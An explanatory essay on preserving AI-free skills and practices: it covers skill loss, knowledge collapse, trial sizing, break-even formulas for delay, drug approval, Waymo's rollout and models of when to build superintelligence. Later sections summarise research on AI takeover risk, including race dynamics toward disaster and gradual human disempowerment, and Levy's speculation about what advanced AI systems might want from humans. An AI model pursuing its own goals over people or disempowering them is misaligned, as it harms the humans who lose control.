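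Henrich's growth formula can be used to estimate roughly how many people are needed to keep a skill, based on the ratio of copying error to the spread of results. The hard skill that needed 616 people had a ratio of 7. A ratio of 5 requires 83 people, a ratio of 3 about 11, and a ratio of 1 only two. Zhong and colleagues give advanced mathematics as an example of a skill with a high ratio, because it is hard to learn and beginners tend to make similar mistakes.

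These numbers are only a guide, because the formula leaves out textbooks and recordings, which can slow the loss. A fallback needs only adequate skill, so a slow decline from a high level might not matter for decades.

Some professions will run short of cases before they run short of people. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped changing after their first 300 colonoscopies. To maintain a reserve of 100 doctors trained without AI, each with a 25-year career, a country would have to train four a year. Their training would take 1,200 unaided colonoscopies a year, in addition to those the reserve needs to stay in practice.

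### Knowledge collapse

AI advice could also reduce what a whole profession knows. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which good decisions need both general knowledge that is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge about the case at hand, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about that patient and, as a by-product, adds a little to what all doctors know. If AI supplies the specific knowledge, doctors make less effort and add less to this shared knowledge.

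General knowledge also goes out of date. If X is its precision in one period, its precision in the next is

1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + c)),

where c is what people's efforts add and Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods. When X is small, the loss in each period is about Σ²X². Halving the stock of knowledge therefore cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter.

People with less general knowledge also have less reason to make an effort, because specific knowledge is useless to them on its own. Whether general knowledge recovers after a fall depends on the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent. It recovers if the elasticity is below 4 and dwindles away if it is above 4. With an elasticity of 2, halving the stock of general knowledge halves effort, which is still more than the quarter needed to keep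 the stock from falling further. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little.

Below that line, better AI reduces people's general knowledge but can't eliminate it. Above it, a community whose general knowledge falls below a certain level eventually loses all of it, and better AI raises that level. If the AI is accurate enough, the community loses its general knowledge no matter how much it started with.

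An elasticity of 4 is high, and implies that a 10 per cent cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured the elasticity. They also review evidence from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. The number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. The fall fits the model, but programmers may have moved their discussions somewhere private, or spent the time they saved on harder problems.

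The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although AI has already helped scientists design new proteins. In another version by Acemoglu and colleagues, AI does add some, and general knowledge still collapses, but not to zero.

A group of people who keep learning whatever the AI can do would also preserve some knowledge. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who pass on what they know for the sake of the young, and argues that even a small group would remove the trap at zero. The formula supports this: if the group adds a small amount r of knowledge in every period, it can by itself maintain a stock of roughly √r/Σ, so a group that contributes a quarter as much still preserves half as much knowledge. But the stock could still be very low. An archive would go out of date because it adds no new knowledge.

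According to the MIT Stone Center, the model implies a temporary ban on AI that gives such case-by-case advice, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. That would make today's advice worse for everyone who follows it. Paying some experts to keep working without AI looks much cheaper. Doctors must already train for a minimum number of years, which has a similar effect.

In the model, communities that share general knowledge only among themselves collapse more easily when they are small, which is a reason not to cut those experts off from everybody else. But people can share knowledge widely without using one system to combine it. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one matter.

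### Would advanced AI want people to stay different?

Levy gives a reason to think that advanced AI systems would themselves want human variety to survive. The argument starts from the claim that humans owe their success more to culture than to intelligence. Levy supports this claim with stories of explorers who died in places where local people knew how to live. Six of Strain's men, for example, died in Panama.

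AI systems could develop a culture too, and Levy thinks they would then need disagreement. People are better at finding faults in other people's ideas than in their own, so a group reasons better when its members start from different views. Human cultures already provide different views, so an AI system that wanted to learn would have a reason to keep people flourishing and thinking for themselves.

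Levy admits that AI systems might simulate the diversity instead, which is a serious problem for the argument because simulation only has to use less land and energy than people do. Critics are also worth keeping only if they are right often enough or know something the others don't, and fewer people will meet that standard as AI improves. Even then, a few small communities might be enough, just as a seed bank needs only a few seeds of each variety. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI system that doesn't care about learning.

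Nobody should rely on AI systems to protect human variety. Levy's reasoning works better as advice to people, who can keep different practices going now, while they don't know which AI recommendations are wrong.

### Protecting variety by law

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) calls for governments to protect human culture through regulation. The title is Sahoo's term for a process in which AI takes over how communities produce, choose, pass on and argue about culture, until culture no longer serves people and they can't tell that this has happened. People may not notice a change in their culture the way they notice losing a job, because culture shapes what they want.

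Sahoo proposes an index that measures how much culture people still make, select and take part in themselves, and how varied AI output is. Citizens' assemblies, drawn by lot with guaranteed places for minority cultures, would set binding priorities. Regulators would turn these into rules, such as licence payments that keep human creators in business. An international body would help countries recognise one another's rules, so that countries with strict rules lose less by acting first.

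The payments are the most useful part for preserving skills, because they support people who still do the work. A government could also use the index to see when too few people in a field are working without AI.

A minimum level of diversity for AI output would do less to preserve such practices. Sahoo measures diversity by entropy, which is higher when there are more kinds of output in more equal amounts, and compares AI output with what humans produce. If people make four kinds of music in equal amounts, the entropy is 2 bits. If they drop two of the kinds, it falls to 1 bit, and an AI system that makes only the remaining two in equal amounts matches the human level. Sahoo recognises this problem and says the assemblies would have to reset the minimum. But an AI system that made a hundred kinds of music would also meet the minimum, even if nobody could still play any of them.

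Assemblies working in 18-month cycles would have to approve new kinds of cultural AI before release. Sahoo proves that an application causes no cultural harm while it awaits approval, though it also does no good in that time. Sahoo also accepts that an assembly might freely choose more AI, and sees no clean way to resolve this problem.

### Who should go without

People who stay on the older practice may get worse results, so it matters how they are chosen. Random assignment is fair when informed experts still disagree about which option is better, both options are acceptable, and somebody will stop the trial once the answer is clear. The ethics approval for the Polish trial waived individual consent, partly because the device was already approved and minimally invasive. Budzyń and colleagues note that many observational studies have found no benefit from AI in colonoscopy, so whether it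 helps is still an open question.

Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for radiologists working without it. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group. A hospital with enough AI for everyone would now struggle to justify randomly assigning women to screening without it. If the hospital didn't have enough, a lottery would still be fair, because some women would have to wait anyway.

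Hospitals can often keep a fallback without denying any patient the help of AI. A radiologist can read an X-ray unaided, write down a judgement, and only then look at what the AI found, so the patient benefits from both. The hospital gives up some of the labour that AI would save. In the Swedish trial, the full saving was 44 per cent of the reading work.

Volunteers are enough to maintain a fallback and develop new methods. A doctor or farmer who likes working without AI will probably keep up the skill better than one who is required to. But relying on volunteers can easily bias a comparison between people who use AI and people who don't. Suppose AI health advice has no effect. Half the population is careful about its health and has a 4 per cent chance of serious illness, while the other half has an 8 per cent chance. One person in ten volunteers to go without AI, and three-quarters of the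 volunteers are careful people. Then 5 per cent of the volunteers fall seriously ill, compared with 6.1 per cent of everyone else, so the AI advice appears to do harm.

Researchers can avoid this by recruiting people who would accept either option and assigning them to one by lot. The result may not apply to people who insist on one option. Children can't agree to this themselves, so a school that keeps an older method should choose one that was standard until recently and let parents move their children out.

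### A hospital with two AI-free doctors

A hospital with 20 doctors who each do 250 colonoscopies a year could choose two at random, from those willing, to work without AI for a year. The other 18 would use AI but turn it off in one session out of twenty, on randomly chosen days. The booking office would assign patients to doctors at random, unless a patient objected.

This design can distinguish between explanations that the Polish study couldn't. If the 18 doctors get worse at unaided work and the two who work without AI do not, reliance on AI is the likely cause. If all 20 get worse, the patients or the workload have probably changed.

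Two doctors are too few for a firm answer, because doctors differ so much. Before they used AI, the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rates ranged from 11.6 to 37.3 per cent. A better study would pool results from about ten hospitals and compare each doctor with his or her own earlier rate. Even if doctors did not differ, one hospital could reliably detect only a gap of about 6 percentage points in a year, while ten could detect a gap of about 2.

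The main drawback is that doctors miss adenomas that AI would have helped them find. The table uses the 3-point gap from Poland and the average gain of 8.1 points that Budzyń and colleagues cite from 20 randomised trials.

| | Patients examined without AI each year | Extra patients with missed adenomas, 3-point gain | Extra patients with missed adenomas, 8.1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI-free doctors | 500 | 15 | 41 |
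| Unaided sessions by the other 18 | 225 | 7 | 18 |
| Total | 725 | 22 | 59 |

Patients examined without AI could lose almost nothing if experienced doctors gain as little from it as they did in Norway. Many of the extra growths found with AI are small, and nobody yet knows whether finding more of them prevents deaths. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* also reports that doctors remove 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps with AI. Patients examined without it avoid some of these removals, which may be unnecessary. The hospital might have to pay for a half-time post to manage the lottery and the records.

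The unaided sessions are hard to justify as practice for a breakdown. If the AI failed for two weeks, about 190 patients would have unaided examinations, and a 6-point loss of skill would mean missed adenomas in about 12 of them. If that happened once every five years, regular practice would prevent misses in at most two or three patients a year, while the sessions would lead to misses in between 7 and 18. The hospital could run them for a few weeks a year, long enough to measure whether skill is slipping. For practice, doctors could search recorded examinations for adenomas, which puts no patient at risk. They would still handle the instrument every day, because the AI only helps with the looking.

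## What waiting costs

When a hospital switches its AI off for a comparison and a doctor misses an adenoma that the system would have marked, the patient is worse off. This loss is a forgone benefit, the good that a sound recommendation would have done when or where people held it back. Local trials and staged rollouts cause the same kind of loss, so they are worth running only if the harm they prevent is greater than the good they delay.

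Waiting mostly harms people outside the trial sites, especially those with few alternatives. When a ministry holds back AI medical advice, someone who can see a specialist next week loses little, but someone who lives a day's journey from the nearest clinic may lose the only advice available. If the ministry tests in its richest districts first, as China's ministries tended to do, the person far from a clinic waits longest. It could start with the places that have most to gain, but their residents would then be the first exposed to any hidden fault, with fewer doctors to notice it.

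People who lose out through delay seldom know it. Parents can complain about a bad curriculum, but they can't complain that their child would have read better with one that never reached the school. Officials therefore hear much more about the harm from adopting something bad than about the harm from delaying something good, and may wait too long even when they mean well.

### A break-even formula

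Suppose a community that follows a recommendation gains b a year if the advice is sound and loses h a year if the advice has a hidden fault, which has probability p. A fault takes L years to show at the first sites. A community that has already adopted the advice then needs another R years to undo the damage, and loses h in each of them.

If the later adopters wait L years and the advice proves faulty, each of them avoids L + R years of harm. If it proves sound, each has lost L years of benefit. On average, waiting pays when

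p × h × (L + R) > (1 − p) × b × L.

If there is a 5 per cent chance of a fault that people can undo at once, R is zero, L cancels out, and waiting is better only if the harm is more than 19 times the benefit. With the same chance of a fault, if the harm equals the benefit and a fault takes two years to show, waiting is better only if the damage would take more than 36 years to undo.

The table shows how many times larger than the benefit the harm must be for a two-year wait to break even.

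| Years needed to undo the harm | 1% chance of a fault | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 19 | 4 |
| 2 | 49.5 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 18 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 38 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 0.2 |

As in Gans's model, waiting is most valuable where harm is hard to undo. It is far more useful for a new constitution than for an acne cream. This weakens the case for making local trials a general rule. People would do better to act on most everyday advice right away while someone monitors the results.

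Waiting is even harder to justify when a harm is slow to appear. If damage takes 18 years to undo and the chance of a fault is 5 per cent, a two-year wait breaks even when the harm is 1.9 times the benefit. If the fault takes 20 years to show, everyone has to wait 20 years, and the harm must be 10 times the benefit for the wait to break even. Letting most places adopt the advice and paying a few to keep the older practice will often sacrifice less, because only those few go without the benefit.

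The formula also assumes that the trial is certain to find the fault. If the trial has only a 65 per cent chance of finding it, as with the ten sites in the earlier example, the break-even ratio rises from 19 to 29.

### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, all the evidence arrives at the end of the wait, but in practice some arrives earlier. If a fault has an even chance of showing in the first year, a year without trouble lowers the chance that there is a fault from 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent. For a harm that people can undo at once, the ratio needed to justify more waiting then doubles, from 19 to 38. This is a reason to let later adopters in gradually instead of making them all wait for a final report.

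Some benefits also compound. Suppose advice on running an economy would raise a region's growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year. A two-year delay would leave the region about 2 per cent poorer in every later year than if it had started at once. The formula includes only the loss during the delay. Harms can compound too, as when a child who reads badly at eight falls behind in other subjects.

Extinction doesn't fit the formula. Nobody can undo it, so R is infinite, and by the formula waiting is better, however unlikely extinction is. But the same would be true of a trivial harm that lasted for ever, which can't be right. A trial in a few towns wouldn't help either if the fault could kill everyone.

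### How many people to include

A trial exposes some people to the worse of two options so that others can have the better one. Statisticians call this a trade-off between exploring (trying options to learn) and exploiting (using whatever looks best so far).

*Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) works out how many customers a company should include when it tests two versions of an advertisement before sending the version that did better to the rest. The same reasoning applies to patients or pupils. Let n be the number of people who try each option, and N the total number who will receive either one, including those in the trial. Half the people in the trial get the worse option, so the loss during the trial rises in proportion to n. A larger trial makes a wrong choice less likely and less serious, so the expected loss per person afterwards falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the total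 loss afterwards is roughly proportional to N/n. The sum of the two losses is smallest when n is proportional to the square root of N.

Their exact formula is

n = √(Nk/4 + (3k/4)²) − 3k/4.

Here k is the square of a ratio: how widely individuals' results vary, divided by how widely an option's true average result might vary. The table is based on an assumed ratio of ten, so k is 100.

| People who will use the result | Best number to try each option | Share of people in the trial |
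|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 431 | 8.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,926 | 1.0% |
| 100,000,000 | 49,925 | 0.1% |

A country of 100 million people should run a trial ten times as large as a country of one million should, but that trial exposes only a tenth as large a share of its population. Large populations can therefore learn a great deal with little risk per person. A village that tests advice only for itself should do very little testing. If the rest of the country will use the village's result, the trial should be far larger than the village would choose, which is another reason for the national government to pay for it.

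Researchers usually choose the size of a trial without considering how many people will use the result. The standard rule requires about 1,570 people in each group to detect a difference as large as the typical spread between options. It gives the same number for a disease with 1,000 patients, which is too few to fill the trial, and for one with 100 million, for which the trial would be too small. Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov proposed choosing a size that keeps the expected loss from a wrong choice below a set limit. According to *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), trials planned this way can be much smaller than conventional ones.

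When few patients are affected, the best choice can be a very small trial or none at all. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, consider a disease with only 100 patients and an existing treatment that works half the time. If doctors know nothing about a new treatment, they should try it on nine patients and then give everyone else whichever treatment looks better. In an example from *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, where running a trial has a fixed cost of $1 million, it is best to skip the trial and go by existing beliefs if there are fewer than about 3,000 future patients.

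These calculations cover only average results and assume that they arrive quickly. They do not count the time everyone else spends waiting as a loss, and a trial of nine patients would almost certainly miss a rare but deadly side effect. They also assume that individuals respond independently. Pupils in one school share teachers, so a thousand pupils in two schools provide much less evidence than a thousand pupils in fifty.

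### Fifty years of argument about drug approval

Economists' longest-running debate about forgone benefit is over medicines. In 1962 the US Congress made drug companies prove that a new drug worked before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could approve it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16.

Congress wanted to keep useless drugs off the market, so a fall in the number of new drugs doesn't show that patients lost anything. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) describes how Peltzman checked whether the missing drugs were the bad ones. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it. If fewer new drugs were disappointing doctors, their sales should also have held up better than before, but they didn't. Peltzman concluded that the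 law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines.

Sales are a weak test of whether drugs work because doctors and patients often can't tell, which is why we have trials. It is also unknown which diseases the missing drugs would have treated. But Peltzman led later economists to count patients who never received a drug as well as those a drug had harmed.

In 1992 Congress let drug companies pay the FDA fees in return for faster decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005) that quicker access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that later left the market for safety reasons at 56,000 years of life at most.

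One of those drugs was Vioxx, an arthritis treatment that Merck introduced in 1999 and withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. The low estimate of harm relied on reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA, and people never report most side effects. David Graham and colleagues studied the records of a large Californian health provider and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks across the country. If 44 per cent of them were fatal and each death took away 16 years of life, the lower figure means a loss of more than 600,000 years, twice the largest estimate of what faster review had gained from all drugs together.

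An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths from Vioxx as the product of a model's assumptions, and a slower FDA might have approved the drug anyway. The dispute still shows how much can depend on a single widely used product that does irreversible harm. Better records might have revealed the harm years earlier without delaying any other drug.

The Covid vaccines show the danger of waiting. Moderna had made its first batch for trials by 7 February 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine that December. Mulligan estimates that a six-month delay to vaccines would cost the United States between $0.7 trillion and $2 trillion. The estimate includes the work and ordinary life that people give up to avoid infection, as well as deaths, which Mulligan values at $2.1 million each because most victims were old or ill. Anyone deciding whether to wait has to weigh that cost against whatever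 researchers could learn about a vaccine's safety in those six months.

Mulligan also points out that while people had no vaccine, they closed schools and skipped medical appointments, and nobody had to prove that these measures were safe or effective. Similarly, some people who can't get an AI recommendation through official channels will follow a rumour or ask a chatbot that nobody has checked, rather than go back to a well-tested custom. A ministry should compare the recommendation with what people will do without it.

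### Waymo's expansion

Waymo's driverless cars provide a more direct measure of the benefits lost by waiting. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's AI system drives the car rather than giving the passenger a recommendation. But the company has expanded city by city, so most places have had to wait.

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It found that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. That is about three fewer injury crashes per million miles. The total included 55 fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Suppose a city delays Waymo's arrival by a year in which its cars would have driven 20 million miles. If those miles would have replaced average human driving, the delay leads to about 62 extra injury crashes, four of them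 causing serious injury or death. The number would be lower if many passengers would otherwise have taken a train.

The company has an interest in these results, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurers' research body, also found a large advantage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. The rate was 68 per cent lower than for human drivers across four cities, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), but in Austin it was higher. Waymo was new to Austin, so this may be chance. But a system that drives well in Phoenix may also need time to adapt to another city, which would be a reason to expand in steps.

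Waymo introduced freeway driving in steps too. By November 2026 it had allowed it in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Then California barred its cars from freeways because some of them had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) covers both the ban and the company's safety record, which can look contradictory.

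A low average crash rate over 270 million miles is weak evidence of how a car will behave at a closed lane with police waving traffic aside, because such situations are rare. The freeway problem was also easy to contain, because Waymo could take its cars off freeways almost at once and keep them on city streets. By the break-even formula, then, there was little reason to delay freeway driving for years beforehand. But nobody can undo a fatal crash at freeway speed, so it made sense to stop before one happened.

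Expanding by city gave only limited protection. Eight areas avoided the problem because Waymo hadn't yet offered freeway service there. The five areas that had it were hardly independent trials, because Waymo's cars run much the same software everywhere and every city has roadworks.

### When to build superintelligence

The dispute about delay is sharpest over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. No town could test it for its neighbours, and a failure might kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long warned about this danger, but he has also tried to estimate the losses from delay.

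*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. Superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including ageing. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect 1,400 years. Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises the life expectancy of people alive today as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below 97 per cent.

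The choice is less stark if people can wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the chance of disaster if the launch happened today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table gives some results.

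| Chance of disaster today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of disaster by more than the chance that a person who would have survived a launch dies during that year. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points. The chance of such a death is also roughly 2 per cent, so there is little reason to wait for long.

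Bostrom then adds two reasons for caution to the model. Most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it, and many care less about the distant future than about the next few years. Allowing for either usually lengthens the best delay, but seldom by decades. Giving extra weight to the interests of the old, the sick and the poor shortens it, because they have the least to lose and are least able to wait. Delay in adopting ordinary AI advice likewise does the most harm to people with few alternatives.

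All of this counts only people who are alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that it ignores future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Replying to critics in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepted that counting only present people isn't the view he would endorse all things considered, but thought it could be part of a more plausible view.

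The best delay depends heavily on whom we count. If humanity might otherwise last another million years, and each of those years matters equally, then one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as losing 10,000 years. Waiting is still risky on this view, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs AI risk against such background dangers. Suppose these carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and a successful launch would remove them. With the same 20 per cent risk from AI, falling by a tenth each year, the best delay is 29 years instead of eight months.

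Nobody knows the true level of background danger, and a higher level would shorten the delay. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity. But Bostrom's model can justify an immediate launch at far higher risks than that, so the dispute is much more about whose lives count than about the mathematics.

Haggstrom's other objection is about consent. Most people would be horrified by the offer of a very long life in exchange for a substantial chance that everyone dies, and Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes that risk. This is a strong objection to a small group choosing for everyone. A long delay would also impose a choice on other people, including patients who will die before it ends, but unlike extinction, it leaves survivors who can change their minds.

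Bostrom's only policy suggestion from the models is that developers move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence and then be ready to pause before using it widely. Researchers could learn most in the first months of having the real system to test. In a version of the model with safety tests, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails, so the launch date can't be fixed in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit rests on a similar idea.

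Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early and nothing seemed to happen, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. A temporary ban could become permanent, or governments could build a dangerous surveillance system to enforce it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so progress would jump suddenly when it ended. And a pause by careful developers might leave the work to rivals who do not wait.

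## Whether competition would allow restraint

Adopters of AI advice also have rivals who don't wait. A company or country that holds back an AI recommendation until trial results arrive competes with others that follow it at once. On this basis, people object that competition would defeat any attempt to test advice gradually:

1. Most advice from a good AI system is sound, so early adopters usually gain.
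2. The gain buys them market share, territory or talented staff.
3. Others copy them because they are doing well. Fewer people copy those who waited, and some of those go out of business or lose their independence.
4. Waiting becomes rarer, even where it was wise.

If this is right, selection now works against anyone who tries to test AI advice.

Suppose early adoption brings a 3 per cent advantage every year. A competitor who refuses to adopt is 14 per cent behind after five years (1/1.03⁵ ≈ 0.86) and about half the early adopter's size after 23. A competitor who waits two years for a trial and then adopts sound advice is 6 per cent behind, and the gap may stop growing there. A short trial is therefore a much smaller competitive disadvantage than permanent refusal.

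How much a 6 per cent gap matters depends on who is competing. A shop with a thin profit margin may close if its costs are 6 per cent above its rival's. A school district that falls 6 per cent behind its neighbour will probably keep most of its pupils. Countries seldom conquer each other now, but one with a weaker army has reason to worry.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

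A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care which of them wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, a loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

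s = μ/(en),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 2, meaning skill can affect a team's score twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
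|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' positions. A team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, takes fewer precautions, and this outweighs the extra care taken by teams that know they are far ahead.

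In the model, the first team to finish takes everything, only the winner's precautions matter, and a disaster hurts all the teams equally. These assumptions suit developers of very powerful AI better than towns that follow AI advice. A town that adopts a reading programme first doesn't end the race, and it bears most of the harm if the programme is bad, so it is under less pressure to hurry.

In the model, teams already know exactly how dangerous it is to skip precautions, and what they learn is how far ahead their rivals are. A trial of AI advice mostly reveals the danger, so the model's result about information isn't an argument for hiding trial results.

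### Handing decisions to AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that needs no winner or sudden disaster. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending and workers receive about 60 per cent of national income.

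If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the second reason disappears and the first weakens. A firm that keeps close human oversight decides more slowly than one that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments, so it loses business. People stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes it harder to return that work to humans. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to keep its citizens content. Companies can also use their new wealth to influence the laws and public opinion that might have restrained them.

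This argument broadens the result from Zhong and colleagues' model, where people who let AI do their work displaced everyone else in a mixed population. It assumes three things: that AI becomes the more competitive choice for nearly every task, that institutions treat people well largely because they need them, and that people fail to agree on limits in time. The second assumption is the most doubtful. Norway's government receives a great deal of oil money and still answers to its voters, although it also depends on their work.

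*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for taking uninterrupted technical progress for granted. A long stall would give institutions time to adapt, but there is little sign of one at present. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, competition between groups would also stop protecting people. Governments that failed to meet basic human needs have tended to collapse eventually, because they relied on the people they were failing. An institution staffed by AI could treat people badly and still outgrow its rivals. People running trials that compared districts by economic output could then recommend the practices that served residents worst, so they would have to measure residents' well-being directly.

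### When bad advice catches up with early adopters

One reply to the objection is that competitors lose ground by being reckless as well as by being slow. If a recommendation is bad, those who rushed to follow it fall behind those who waited.

Adopting AI recommendations in stages limits harm only if the harm appears while some firms are still waiting. Suppose following some advice increases a firm's assets by 3 per cent a year for ten years, then causes a crisis that destroys 40 per cent of them. Firms that followed the advice end up 19 per cent worse off than if they had never followed it. But if companies take over any rival that falls 20 per cent behind, the last firm that waited is taken over in the eighth year, before the crisis.

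Luck can also hide the danger of following untested advice. Suppose the advice adds 3 per cent a year but carries a 2 per cent yearly risk of ruin. After 20 years, a third of its followers have failed. The survivors are 81 per cent ahead of everyone who held back, and newcomers will want to copy them. To learn the true odds, somebody has to keep a list of everyone who took the advice at the start, including those who later failed.

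So this reply is good for quick and obvious harms, which people would probably have caught anyway, and poor for slow or rare ones.

### Liability and professional rules

Law already slows some adoption. A doctor who injures a patient by following a chatbot's advice may be sued or lose their licence, so doctors have reason to wait for evidence even if a rival clinic doesn't.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, would rely on this kind of pressure. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he wants product liability to discipline AI companies, without a system of official approval. The European Union has already chosen strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. Its rules take effect on 9 December 2026.

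Amodei wants regulation as well as liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds Amodei's plans too weak but agrees with him on this point. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz calls liability vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

Liability seems a weak check on AI advice in particular, because victims can sue only if they know what harmed them. A patient who reacts badly to a drug may work out the cause, but a 30-year-old who reads few books will not trace this to a primary school curriculum. Liability can also encourage adoption. Once most doctors use an AI system, a doctor who works without it may have to explain a missed tumour in court.

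### How fast organisations change

Another reply is that the race is much slower than it looks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI systems to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of AI's effects on society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* made an earlier version of this argument in 2025, comparing AI with electricity and the internet.

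Recent surveys give the argument some support. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

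The profit figure counts against the first step of the objection. If most companies can't yet find any effect on their profits, the ones that waited to adopt AI haven't lost much so far. This could change quickly as the systems improve, and a few firms may already be gaining a lot.

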